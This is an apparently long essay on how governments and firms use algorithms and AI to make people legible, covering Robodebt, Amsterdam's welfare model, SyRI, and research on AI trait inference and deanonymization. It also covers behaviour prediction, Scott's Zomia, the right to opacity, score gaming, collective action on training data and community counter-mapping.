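The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of cases officials had previously reviewed in a year. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, but failing to respond counted against them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system. Some first heard about the debt from a debt collector, and the system could add a 10% penalty.

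The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry. Some welfare recipients went without food, and some killed themselves. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of about A$3,800 each.

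### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam took care in developing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more mistakes. According to a June 2025 account by MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, age and nationality. They hired outside experts to look for bias and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

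The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers gave some cases more weight in training, which removed most of the gap in tests. When Amsterdam tried the model on real applications in 2023, the results were instead biased against Dutch applicants and women. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. The city dropped it that November.

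A larger set of past cases might have made the results more stable, but the city would still have had to decide what counts as fair. Suppose 10% of applicants in one group of 1,000 have made a serious mistake, and 20% in another group of the same size. A model catches half of the mistakes in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group have made one. It then wrongly flags 50 of the 900 people who made no serious mistake in the first group, or 5.6%, and 100 of the 800 in the second, or 12.5%. When groups make mistakes at different rates, no imperfect model can equalise all three of these measures at once.

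Amsterdam counted interventions before expanding the system and stopped when the number rose. Few agencies seem to have required that a risk score reduce interventions to stay in use.

### When checking people becomes cheap

Colorado's score couldn't increase the number of investigations much, because someone still had to drive to each house. Robodebt removed that kind of limit. Earlier reviews took staff time, so the agency kept them for the cases most likely to recover money. Once software could compare the figures, write the letter and raise the debt, almost any discrepancy was worth pursuing.

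These extra cases were less worth pursuing. The commission thought that the 20,000 or so reviews already done each year had probably recovered most of the recoverable money. That left a very large number of small or imaginary debts. Checking them cost the government little, but recipients had to find payslips from up to five years earlier. The agency's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The agency's costs included none of this work, so the work did not raise the threshold.

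A 2025 British law makes some checks easier by letting the welfare department require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and seem to break the rules, for instance by holding more than the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. The government says that an official will consider each case before changing anyone's payments, a step that Robodebt largely lacked. But human review does not prevent false alarms. In 2024 The Guardian reported that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a British system had flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate, which meant that officials had checked more than 200,000 people unnecessarily.

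Defenders of such checks can argue that a short enquiry is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of catching people who take money meant for others. That is probably true for many claimants, but it depends on the agency continuing to pay them during the enquiry and on who bears the burden of proof.

### Challenging the system

Some Robodebt recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher authority, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. People who won no longer owed the debt, but the department kept sending letters to everyone else.

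Outside scrutiny failed as well. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corruption. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging only after its chief legal adviser told it in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

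Dutch campaigners did better by challenging a whole system in advance. The Dutch government used SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The system could link up to 17 categories of data, including people's debts, housing and education. The government wouldn't reveal how the model worked, and even the judges couldn't check how it reached its results. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because it did not fairly balance fighting fraud against respecting private life. The campaigners did not have to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been very difficult because the government did not tell people they had been flagged. A newer law, in force since March 2025, again lets Dutch agencies pool data to look for crime and fraud, and critics call it "Super SyRI".

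The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get them reviewed, that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit such systems. Colorado's score would only partly meet these standards. Its developers have published the full list of data it could draw on, but not which items it uses, and families whom workers decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

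The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, but the same data protection law covers public agencies. The right applies to decisions that a machine makes or largely determines. In courts and welfare offices, most scores are only advice to an official, and the more freely the official can ignore a score, the weaker a person's claim to have it explained.

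## How well can AI systems read and predict people now?

Risk scores in courts and welfare offices mostly use facts already recorded in databases, such as missed court dates and past claims. People reveal much more about themselves in messages, phone calls and photographs. Governments and firms have been able to store these cheaply for years, but they were of little use until someone read or listened to them. Language models can now do most of that reading. Researchers have also used them to predict what particular people will say and do, with weaker results.

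### Too many recordings, too few listeners

If a security agency recorded an hour of phone calls a week from each of 100,000 people, it would collect 5.2 million hours a year, enough to occupy 2,600 full-time listeners. Few agencies could afford that many, so they would listen only to some suspects. The agency would not know what most of the 100,000 people had said, even though it had recorded their calls.

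The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI and Mass Spying* (2023) that somebody still had to make sense of the conversations that phone taps and spyware collected. Governments could censor posts that contained particular words, but people could easily get round that. In *AI and Spying* (2026), Schneier notes that a model can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. An agency can also run a model on recordings it made years ago, when the people in them could reasonably assume that nobody would ever listen.

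The same applies to data that nobody collected for spying. In a statement about its dealings with the US Department of War, the AI company Anthropic pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI did not explicitly prohibit this use of purchased data.

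### Guessing traits from comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how much models could infer about people from their online writing. They asked nine models to guess eight traits, including age, income and location, from 520 Reddit profiles. In one of their illustrations, a commenter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex.

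GPT-4's answers counted as right when they matched those of the researchers, who had read the same comments and could also search the web. The researchers counted only the 1,066 answers they were fairly sure of, out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight traits), and they picked forums where people tend to give away personal details. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can infer traits from comments nearly as well as a careful person, but it doesn't show that most people's comments reveal all eight traits.

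GPT-4 and the researchers differed much more in speed and cost than in skill. The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles, or 13 minutes per profile, and they estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Profiling a million people would take about 108 staff a full year at the human rate, or around 900 hours of computing at GPT-4's rate.

Later models can also interpret images. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), models that combined posts and pictures inferred private traits more accurately than people did, though the profiles were invented. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a trend in April 2025 of giving ChatGPT photos of dim bars and street corners, which it often located correctly. Only 5.8% of the privacy research that paper surveyed dealt with such inferences, so there is little evidence on how accurate they are for ordinary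 people.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify people by name from their online posts, rather than only infer traits such as age, job and city. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links from a summary of each person's posts and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

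The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It seems to have identified 9 of 33, though they had to judge the matches by hand.

In a larger test, a different system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. With its confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the accounts. An older method designed for structured data found 0.1%. People who had written more were easier to find. When the researchers matched Reddit users by their comments on films, with 90% of matches correct, they found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

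These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say their test profiles were easier than average. Every profile in the larger test also had a matching account, whereas police might search 10,000 accounts of which only 100 belong to people on their list. A system with the same success rate would correctly name about 45 of those 100. If it also wrongly named someone for 0.46% of the other 9,900, the rate per profile in the test, it would add about 45 wrong names, and half of its matches would be wrong. Low base rates cause the same problem for risk scores.

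Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. Investigators used to reserve this work for important targets, but at a few dollars per person, it may now be worth identifying someone who has only made a rude remark about a mayor.

### Predicting choices in the laboratory

The models described so far worked out facts that were already true. Predicting what someone will do next is harder. The best-known attempt is a model called Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, 2024). It is an existing language model given further training on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn which one pays better. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

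Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (equivalent to a probability of about 64%), compared with 0.56 (57%) for specialised psychological models and 0.58 (56%) for the language model it was built from. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also still predicted choices well when the story of a game it had been trained on was changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

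Critics have mostly disputed the claim that Centaur is a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without modelling cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also criticises how its makers interpret the results. An overseer such as a police force wouldn't need to settle this, because it could use good predictions without a theory of the mind. The more important limit for an overseer is that Centaur predicts choices between a few listed options, usually after seeing the same person's earlier choices in the same game, and both conditions are rare outside the laboratory.

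### Simulating a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions. The researchers then told a language model to answer questions as each person would. They have since rerun the study with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

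The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Method | Answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
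| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a score of 85%, which was the simulation's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The new result is 92% by that measure, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which seems a fairer measure.

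This is still an impressive result, and it didn't depend on having the whole interview. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But some of the success came from reading answers rather than predicting them, because the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten. They gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The simulations did no better than a simple average at predicting people's behavior in games with real money.

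### Twins that resemble their neighbours

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring and misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. Squared, that means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question.

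The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 means perfect agreement. Twins given only people's demographics scored 0.746, and a model given no information about them scored 0.734. The 500 answers helped a little with ranking people, since demographics alone gave a lower correlation of 0.15. The twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, different settings and Centaur, but the best correlation they got was 0.23.

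The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Many of Park and colleagues' survey questions covered subjects the person had just discussed, while Peng and colleagues asked about situations that were often new to everyone. The amount and type of information given to the simulation may matter too. Park and colleagues confirmed that a simulation given only demographics resembles a generic person more than the individual, but found that one given both the interview and the survey resembles the individual more. If someone has talked at length about religion, AI systems can probably now predict her views on religion quite well, but her reaction to an unfamiliar job advert much less well.

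### Why life outcomes are harder

Some of the strongest evidence against prediction comes from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which ran in 2017 and published its results in 2020, researchers received data on more than 4,200 families up to the child's ninth birthday. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had struggled to pay for basics. They scored the models with

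R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), teams submitted 160 models, and the best scored only 0.23 for predicting material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The winning models did only slightly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

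In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes had been unusually hard to predict. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly, such as height, household income and whether the parents were married to each other.

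Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test language models. *LifeSentence* (2026) introduces a language model that reads a person's life as a series of sentences, one for each event, and predicts what comes next. An earlier system, life2vec, learned from the records of six million Danes and used sequences of events to predict, with some success, who would die. It is unclear whether such models would do much better on the 484 outcomes. Asking the right question may help more than adding data. In research that Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey predicted births better than a large government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

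A survey answer is easier to predict than whether a parent will lose a job in six years' time. The person surveyed usually holds the opinion already and may have expressed something close to it. The job loss depends on an employer's decisions and on events that haven't happened yet, and even the parent may have little idea whether it will happen.

Group averages are also easier to predict because random errors cancel out. If a model's guess about each of 1,000 people is off by 20 points in a random direction, its estimate of their average will typically be off by less than one point. This is useful to a government that wants to know how a district will react to a new tax. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics.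 *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced some patterns in how people change their beliefs, but warned that they may still be badly wrong about individuals. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the guesses share, though. Peng and colleagues' twins were about as far off on group averages as a survey of ten people would be.

### Weak predictions can still lead to action

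People whose lives are hard to predict can still be harmed by a weak model's predictions. Suppose 10% of families will be evicted, and a model picks out a fifth of families whose risk is 20%, while the rest have a risk of 7.5%. Its R² is about 0.03, the same as Cantrell and colleagues' median. If a child protection agency investigates any family with a risk above 15%, it would investigate no one without the model and a fifth of all families with it. Four in five of those families would not have been evicted. If the threshold were 9%, the agency would investigate every family without the model, and using it would spare four-fifths of them.

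A poor predictor can therefore matter as much to people as a good one. An overseer protects people by accounting for its predictor's inaccuracy when it sets a threshold. Digital twins may make this harder, because a simulated person who answers fluently in the first person is easier to believe than a score of 0.03.

### Can AI record what the register left out?

The village records Scott describes left out whatever a distant official didn't need, such as how good a field's soil was. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to restore some of what such records leave out. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description, an account of what people do that includes the context that gives it meaning. For example, Trobriand Islanders in the Pacific used to cross dangerous waters to trade necklaces and armbands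 that nobody wore. This would look pointless in a table of trade, but an anthropologist who studied the islanders explained that the objects were signs of achievement and standing.

Only trained people could write such descriptions, so large organisations relied on numbers. Kommers and colleagues think a model could draft the descriptions and work out how to code them for each new subject, while experts check a sample.

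Using AI to interpret local terms would answer part of Scott's objection. MacIver measures legibility by how much work the observer has to do, and in the past governments made villagers do most of that work by requiring them to adopt standard names and units. A tax office with a good language model could accept a field described as big enough "for three cows" and convert the description to standard units itself, so people could keep their own terms when dealing with the state.

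But an official with thousands of files still has to decide who gets a payment or a visit, which usually means turning each description back into a category or a number. Kommers and colleagues expect this too, and give the example of scoring social media posts from 0 to 3 for signs of distress. They warn that a system could keep imposing one culture's standard while making the imposition harder to notice, and the official may also miss it. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, on Schneier on Security, argues that AI can make the world legible to a machine without making it legible to the person in charge.

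The proposal is also largely untested, and research on digital twins gives some reason to doubt it. If a model falls back on stereotypes when it simulates an individual, it may do the same when it describes a minority's customs, and an official from the majority would struggle to spot the mistake.

Some communities could be worse off if AI systems understood them accurately. Kommers and colleagues cite work in which models recognised coded political phrases that sound harmless to outsiders, and they accept that a state could use such abilities to punish people for their thoughts. Dialects, nicknames and private jokes have protected people partly because officials couldn't follow them. In Xinjiang, officials detained a woman over four phone calls from her sister abroad. A system that understood the calls might have shown that they were family gossip, but it would also have understood any mention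 of prayer, so whether it helped her would have depended on what the police were looking for.

The worst disasters Scott describes also required a state that could use force and a society too weak to resist it. A planner who understood a village's customs perfectly could still move the villagers against their will, because being understood would give them no power to refuse.

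## Can a community hide, or choose what others see?

Villagers who can't refuse a planner may still be able to hide from him, or show him only what suits them. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* explained why governments wanted legible subjects. Scott later wrote a history of people who seemed to have arranged their lives to avoid becoming legible.

### Hills, root crops and hiding villages

Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is about Zomia, a highland region of 2.5 million square kilometres from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, where about 100 million people from many minorities live. Scott argued that they should be understood as runaways, whose ancestors had spent two thousand years fleeing the slavery, conscription, taxes, epidemics and wars of the lowland kingdoms. The kingdoms saw them instead as leftovers from an earlier stage of history who had not yet discovered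 irrigated rice.

Irrigated rice suited tax collectors because the fields stayed put, the crop ripened all at once and the farmers lived close together nearby. Most hill farmers instead cleared a patch of forest, planted it for a few seasons and moved on. Scott notes that they often grew sixty or more kinds of plant, so an official could hardly list the crops, let alone assess them. Root crops were the hardest to seize. Cassava and sweet potatoes can stay in the ground for up to two years after they ripen, so there is no granary to raid, and soldiers have to dig them up one by one. In the 1980s, many Burmese peasants secretly grew sweet potatoes despite the military government's ban.

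Hill people's identities could change as readily as their fields, so a register of people by tribe would soon have been wrong. On the Malay Peninsula, for example, a family that took up the foraging life of the Semang in effect became Semang, and others became Malay.

In terms of the threshold model, all this protected people more by raising the cost of acting against them and lowering the gain than by making them hard to predict. A ruler had little reason to send an expedition that cost more than he could collect in grain and labour.

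Scott's most extreme case is the recent flight of people from the Karen minority from Burma's army. The army forced many Karen to live beside its bases, where it registered them, gave them identity cards, taxed their trees and fields and made them work as porters. Others fled uphill to what the army called "hiding villages", which seldom had more than seven households, compared with 15 to 25 in an ordinary small village. The people in them grew food on tiny scattered plots and gave up most of their schooling, trade and religious life. Scott doubted that groups broken up this far could last long, because an isolated family has nobody to help it through illness, a raid or a failed crop.

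### Cereals and early states

There is good evidence that crops affected how easily states could form. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) used data on more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies. Those that lived on cereals had more complex political hierarchies and, where tax data were available, heavier taxes. Those that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm. More productive land made no such difference. The researchers propose that farmers must harvest cereals within a short season and then store them, so an elite can confiscate part of the store. Cassava growers can harvest all year, and the roots rot soon after harvest.

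Hierarchy might have caused people to grow cereals, rather than the other way round. Mayshar and colleagues therefore predicted each society's crops from how much better cereals would grow than roots in its soil and climate. They also studied the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Where this change favoured cereals over roots, hierarchy tended to increase. They describe their tests as imperfect because another feature of geography could explain part of the pattern.

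This supports Scott's claim about what states could tax, but not necessarily his claim about why people grew what they did. If soil and climate largely determined what people grew, many root growers escaped taxation without trying to. Maize also complicates his account, because it is a cereal and stores well, yet Scott thought it an excellent crop for fugitives because it grew on slopes too high and steep for rice. A crop can apparently help people hide either because it is hard to seize or because it grows where tax collectors don't go.

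Mayshar and colleagues also present a model in which farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than with no ruler, because he keeps bandits away and can commit to a lower rate of theft. A community that hides from the tax collector may therefore lose protection from others who would rob it.

### Did people really flee to the hills?

Historians have been less convinced by the account of mass flight. Victor Lieberman, a leading historian of the region, found only limited signs of it outside central Vietnam, according to *Zomia reconsidered* (2010). He complained that Scott had made little use of Burmese sources. He also noted that people in the Borneo highlands practised the same shifting cultivation and spoke just as many languages, although no predatory lowland state surrounded them. If hill people there lived this way for other reasons, those in Zomia may have too.

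Scott's boldest suggestion was that some peoples had deliberately given up writing. Sadan (2010), who studied the everyday and ritual language of the Jinghpaw in northern Burma, found no evidence that they had ever done so, and noted that many of their chiefs could read and write when colonial officials first met them. Hills also did not always keep states out. In *Do mountains kill states?*, Leadbetter and Sastrawan describe highlands in Cambodia, Java and the Philippines where archaeologists and historians have found some combination of cities, states, irrigated rice and literature.

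These objections weaken Scott's account of why people lived in the hills more than his account of the effects of living there. A village two weeks' walk from the capital was hard to tax, whatever its founders had intended. But Scott wrote that his argument makes little sense after 1945, when railways, all-weather roads, telephones and helicopters let states reach places that had been too expensive to govern. To hide, a community needs a place where it can live and that would cost the overseer more to reach than it is worth. Satellites, phones and cheap software have left very few such places. People who do stay unreadable also risk collective punishment, as the Kurds did in Iraq.

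### Opacity as a right

Some defenders of opacity treat it as a right, whether or not hiding works. The Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant wrote in *Poetics of Relation* (1990), "We clamor for the right to opacity for everyone." He noticed that the French word for understanding, *comprendre*, contains *prendre*, to take. In his view, Western thought accepts a stranger only after measuring him against its own scale, which reduces him to whatever fits the scale. He thought people could live together, and even love one another, without first demanding a full explanation, and he did not want them to shut themselves away.

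In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), the anthropologist Audra Simpson studies Kahnawà:ke, the Mohawk community near Montreal that she comes from. Many Mohawks do not regard themselves as Canadian or American, and some refuse to vote in those countries' elections or carry their passports. Simpson calls this refusal, and contrasts it with asking a state for recognition, which concedes that the state has the right to decide. She applied the idea to her own research. When people she interviewed about community membership reached something they would not discuss, she stopped asking and left it out.

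Unlike a tactic, refusal can achieve its purpose even when it leaves people worse off. In 2010, a lacrosse team from the Iroquois confederacy, to which the Mohawks belong, missed the world championship in England because Britain would not accept the confederacy's passports. The players could have travelled on American or Canadian passports but refused. The claim behind such a refusal is close to the republican complaint about domination, since it concerns who has the authority to classify people, not what the classifier does next.

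Someone has to hold a right like this, and a community's interests can differ from those of its members. For many years Kahnawà:ke's rules denied people who married non-Indigenous partners the right to live there. In 2018 a Quebec judge ruled this discriminatory. Someone the council wanted to evict might have welcomed outside scrutiny, while others saw the ruling as another case of a Canadian institution deciding who could live on Mohawk land. Glissant's version avoids some of this difficulty because he claimed opacity for everyone, presumably including individuals within a group.

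### When silence counts against people

Even if a government respected a right to opacity, people could have little of it if others had good reason to disclose. Suppose an insurer covers ten drivers, whose expected claims are 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 euros a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, 550 euros. Then it offers a tracking device that proves how safely someone drives, and charges drivers who use it their own expected claims.

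The five safest drivers accept because they will pay 500 or less. The other five average 800, so the insurer raises the price for drivers without a tracker to 800. That gives the 600 and 700 drivers a reason to accept. The remaining three average 900, so the 800 driver accepts, and then the 900 driver. The last driver pays 1,000. Although the insurer never forced anyone to accept, refusing the tracker now reveals as much about a driver as using it.

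*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) argues that privacy law was prepared for firms that dig up people's secrets but not for people who volunteer favourable information about themselves. Technology has made such information easy to prove, so people with clean medical records and high credit scores gain by sharing them. Everyone else then has to share too or look as if they have something to hide, a process economists call unravelling. Consent offers little protection here, because each person who agrees to share makes it harder for the rest to refuse.

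In practice, the process often stops early. If the expense, effort or annoyance of using the tracker amounts to 150 euros for each driver, the four riskiest drivers stay silent and each pays 850. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with bad news often kept quiet, and that others weren't suspicious enough of their silence. A machine learning system may be less prone to this mistake, because it can learn from past records that silent customers cost more, whatever the reason for their silence.

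The easiest way to prevent unravelling is to stop the overseer from using the information, even when people offer it. A 2008 American law, for example, bars health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic information, so a healthy applicant gains nothing by sharing a test result.

### What other people give away

Someone who discloses nothing can also become legible through friends and relatives. James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell (2019) measured how well Twitter users' past posts predicted what they would write next. The posts of eight or nine of a person's contacts contained about 95% as much predictive information as the person's own. A person who left the platform or never joined it could therefore still be fairly predictable as long as their friends kept posting.

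Relatives' DNA can also identify a person. In 2018 California police found a serial murderer by uploading his DNA to a genealogy website where distant cousins had posted theirs. The same year, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that a database of 1.28 million people could link about 60% of Americans of European descent, most of whom had never taken a test, to a third cousin or closer relative.

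More commonly, a firm learns a pattern from people who share their data and applies it to people who share only a little. If 2,000 volunteers reveal both their shopping and their health, a shop can guess the health of millions of customers from what they buy alone. One person's refusal changes almost nothing, and the volunteers can't consent for the others. A community could withhold such a pattern only if nearly all its members refused to share their data and people outside it were too different to learn from.

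### Gaming the score

A person who can't avoid a score may still be able to change it. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, gives the example of a school that admits pupils by how many books their parents own, because this predicts good grades. Once parents learn the rule, they buy books, which don't improve grades if nobody reads them. The paper models this as a game in which the overseer moves first and should choose a rule that still works after people respond.

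The usual response to people gaming a score is to raise the cut-off, which can exclude people who deserved to pass. Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true score is at least 680, and a loan is worth 60 euros to each applicant. Richer applicants can raise their score by harmless tricks, such as moving money between accounts, for 1 euro a point, so they will add up to 60 points. Each point costs poorer applicants 3 euros because they have less spare money to move, so they will add at most 20. If the lender raises its cut-off to 740 to keep out unreliable rich applicants, it also rejects poorer applicants with true scores from 680 to 719.

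A rich applicant with a true score of 680 now spends 60 euros on tricks and gets the loan. A poor applicant with a true score of 700 is a safer borrower, but she would have to spend 120 euros, so she goes without the loan. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that, in general, the better an institution protects itself from gaming, the greater the burden on honest applicants. The burden is heaviest for groups that find it harder to game the system or meet the higher standard.

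An overseer can instead rely on behaviour that is hard to fake. For example, it is easier to send a dozen extra text messages than to get a dozen people to ring. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this approach in a field experiment in Kenya. They used an app to record people's phone use and paid them to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to change. They built scores that put less weight on habits that were easier to change. When people knew the scoring rules and had money to gain, these scores predicted better than ordinary ones.

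An agency whose score relies on features that are hard to fake could publish its rule without making the score easy to game, which would help people check and challenge its decisions. But people trying to escape a hostile agency would lose one of their few defences, because the hardest features to fake are often ones they can't change.

Police can respond to evasion in the same way. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario in which protesters wear masks to defeat facial recognition. The state obtains software that recognises partly covered faces, so the protesters turn to clothing and glasses designed to confuse it. The police then identify people by their irises or the way they walk. The scenario is partly speculative, but it shows how evasion can leave everyone under closer surveillance, including people who never wore a mask.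 Gaming a rule works best when people know the rule, can easily adapt to it and are too few for the overseer to bother changing it.

### Acting together

Groups can influence what a system learns in ways that individuals cannot. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt et al., 2023) studies this. Suppose a job platform trains a model on a million CVs, and 1,000 workers agree to list a particular skill and include the same unusual character in theirs. If only 10 other CVs contain the character, about 99% of the CVs with it come from the group. The model will probably learn to associate the character with the skill, and will then assign that skill to any member who uses the character.

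The researchers tested such strategies on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. A very small fraction of users, acting together, could exert significant control over the results because nobody else was using the signal they had chosen.

Removing a pattern that already exists is much harder for a group. If a tenth of a minority's members stop visiting certain websites, the model can still learn from the other nine-tenths what those visits mean. Collective action also requires that the firm train on data that members control, and that members keep to an agreement the firm can't easily discover. A platform that notices the odd character can delete it. A trade union might manage to organise such an effort, but in a place like Xinjiang the attempt itself would be a reason for arrest.

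### Maps and censuses made by the people in them

Some communities have decided that being missing from official records is more dangerous than appearing in them, and have made their own. In 1995 the geographer Nancy Peluso described villagers in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, whose land appeared on government maps as state forest open to logging companies. With help from activists, the villagers drew maps showing their fields, fruit trees and old settlements, a practice Peluso called counter-mapping.

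Mapping its own land use can help a community win land claims. In the 1970s, Inuit hunters in northern Canada marked on maps where they had travelled, camped and hunted over their lifetimes. Inuit negotiators used this evidence in the land claim that led to the creation of the territory of Nunavut in 1999. In Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo, a village called Rumah Nor won a case against a plantation company in 2001 with the help of a map the community had made. The state legislature soon restricted land surveying to licensed surveyors, which made it much harder for other villages to do the same. An appeal court later reversed the result for Rumah Nor's land, though it accepted the principle of customary rights.

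Mapping also changes what it records. Peluso pointed out that customary rights in Kalimantan often overlapped, so that one family might own a fruit tree on land another family farmed. Maps tend to replace these overlapping rights with a single owner and a fixed boundary. Jefferson Fox and colleagues studied mapping projects across Asia and found that maps could start disputes between neighbouring villages and show outsiders where the valuable land was. The unravelling seen among drivers also occurs among villages. Fox and colleagues saw that as more communities made maps, the rest had less choice, because officials came to treat unmapped land as unclaimed.

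A map can also end up with someone the community did not expect. Between 2006 and 2008, geographers from the University of Kansas helped Zapotec villages in the Mexican state of Oaxaca map their land. The US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office paid for part of the work. A local Indigenous organisation later protested that the villagers had not been told about this funding, while the geographers said they had been open about it.

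People in slums have used censuses in a similar way. In 1985 India's Supreme Court allowed Bombay to evict pavement dwellers if it gave them notice. The charity SPARC then worked with pavement dwellers to count about 6,000 of their households, and published the results as *We, the Invisible*. The census showed that many of them had lived there for years and worked nearby, though officials had treated them as recent arrivals. Residents' federations later counted families living beside the city's railway lines. When the railway needed the land around 2000, about 60,000 people moved to new housing, mostly without force.

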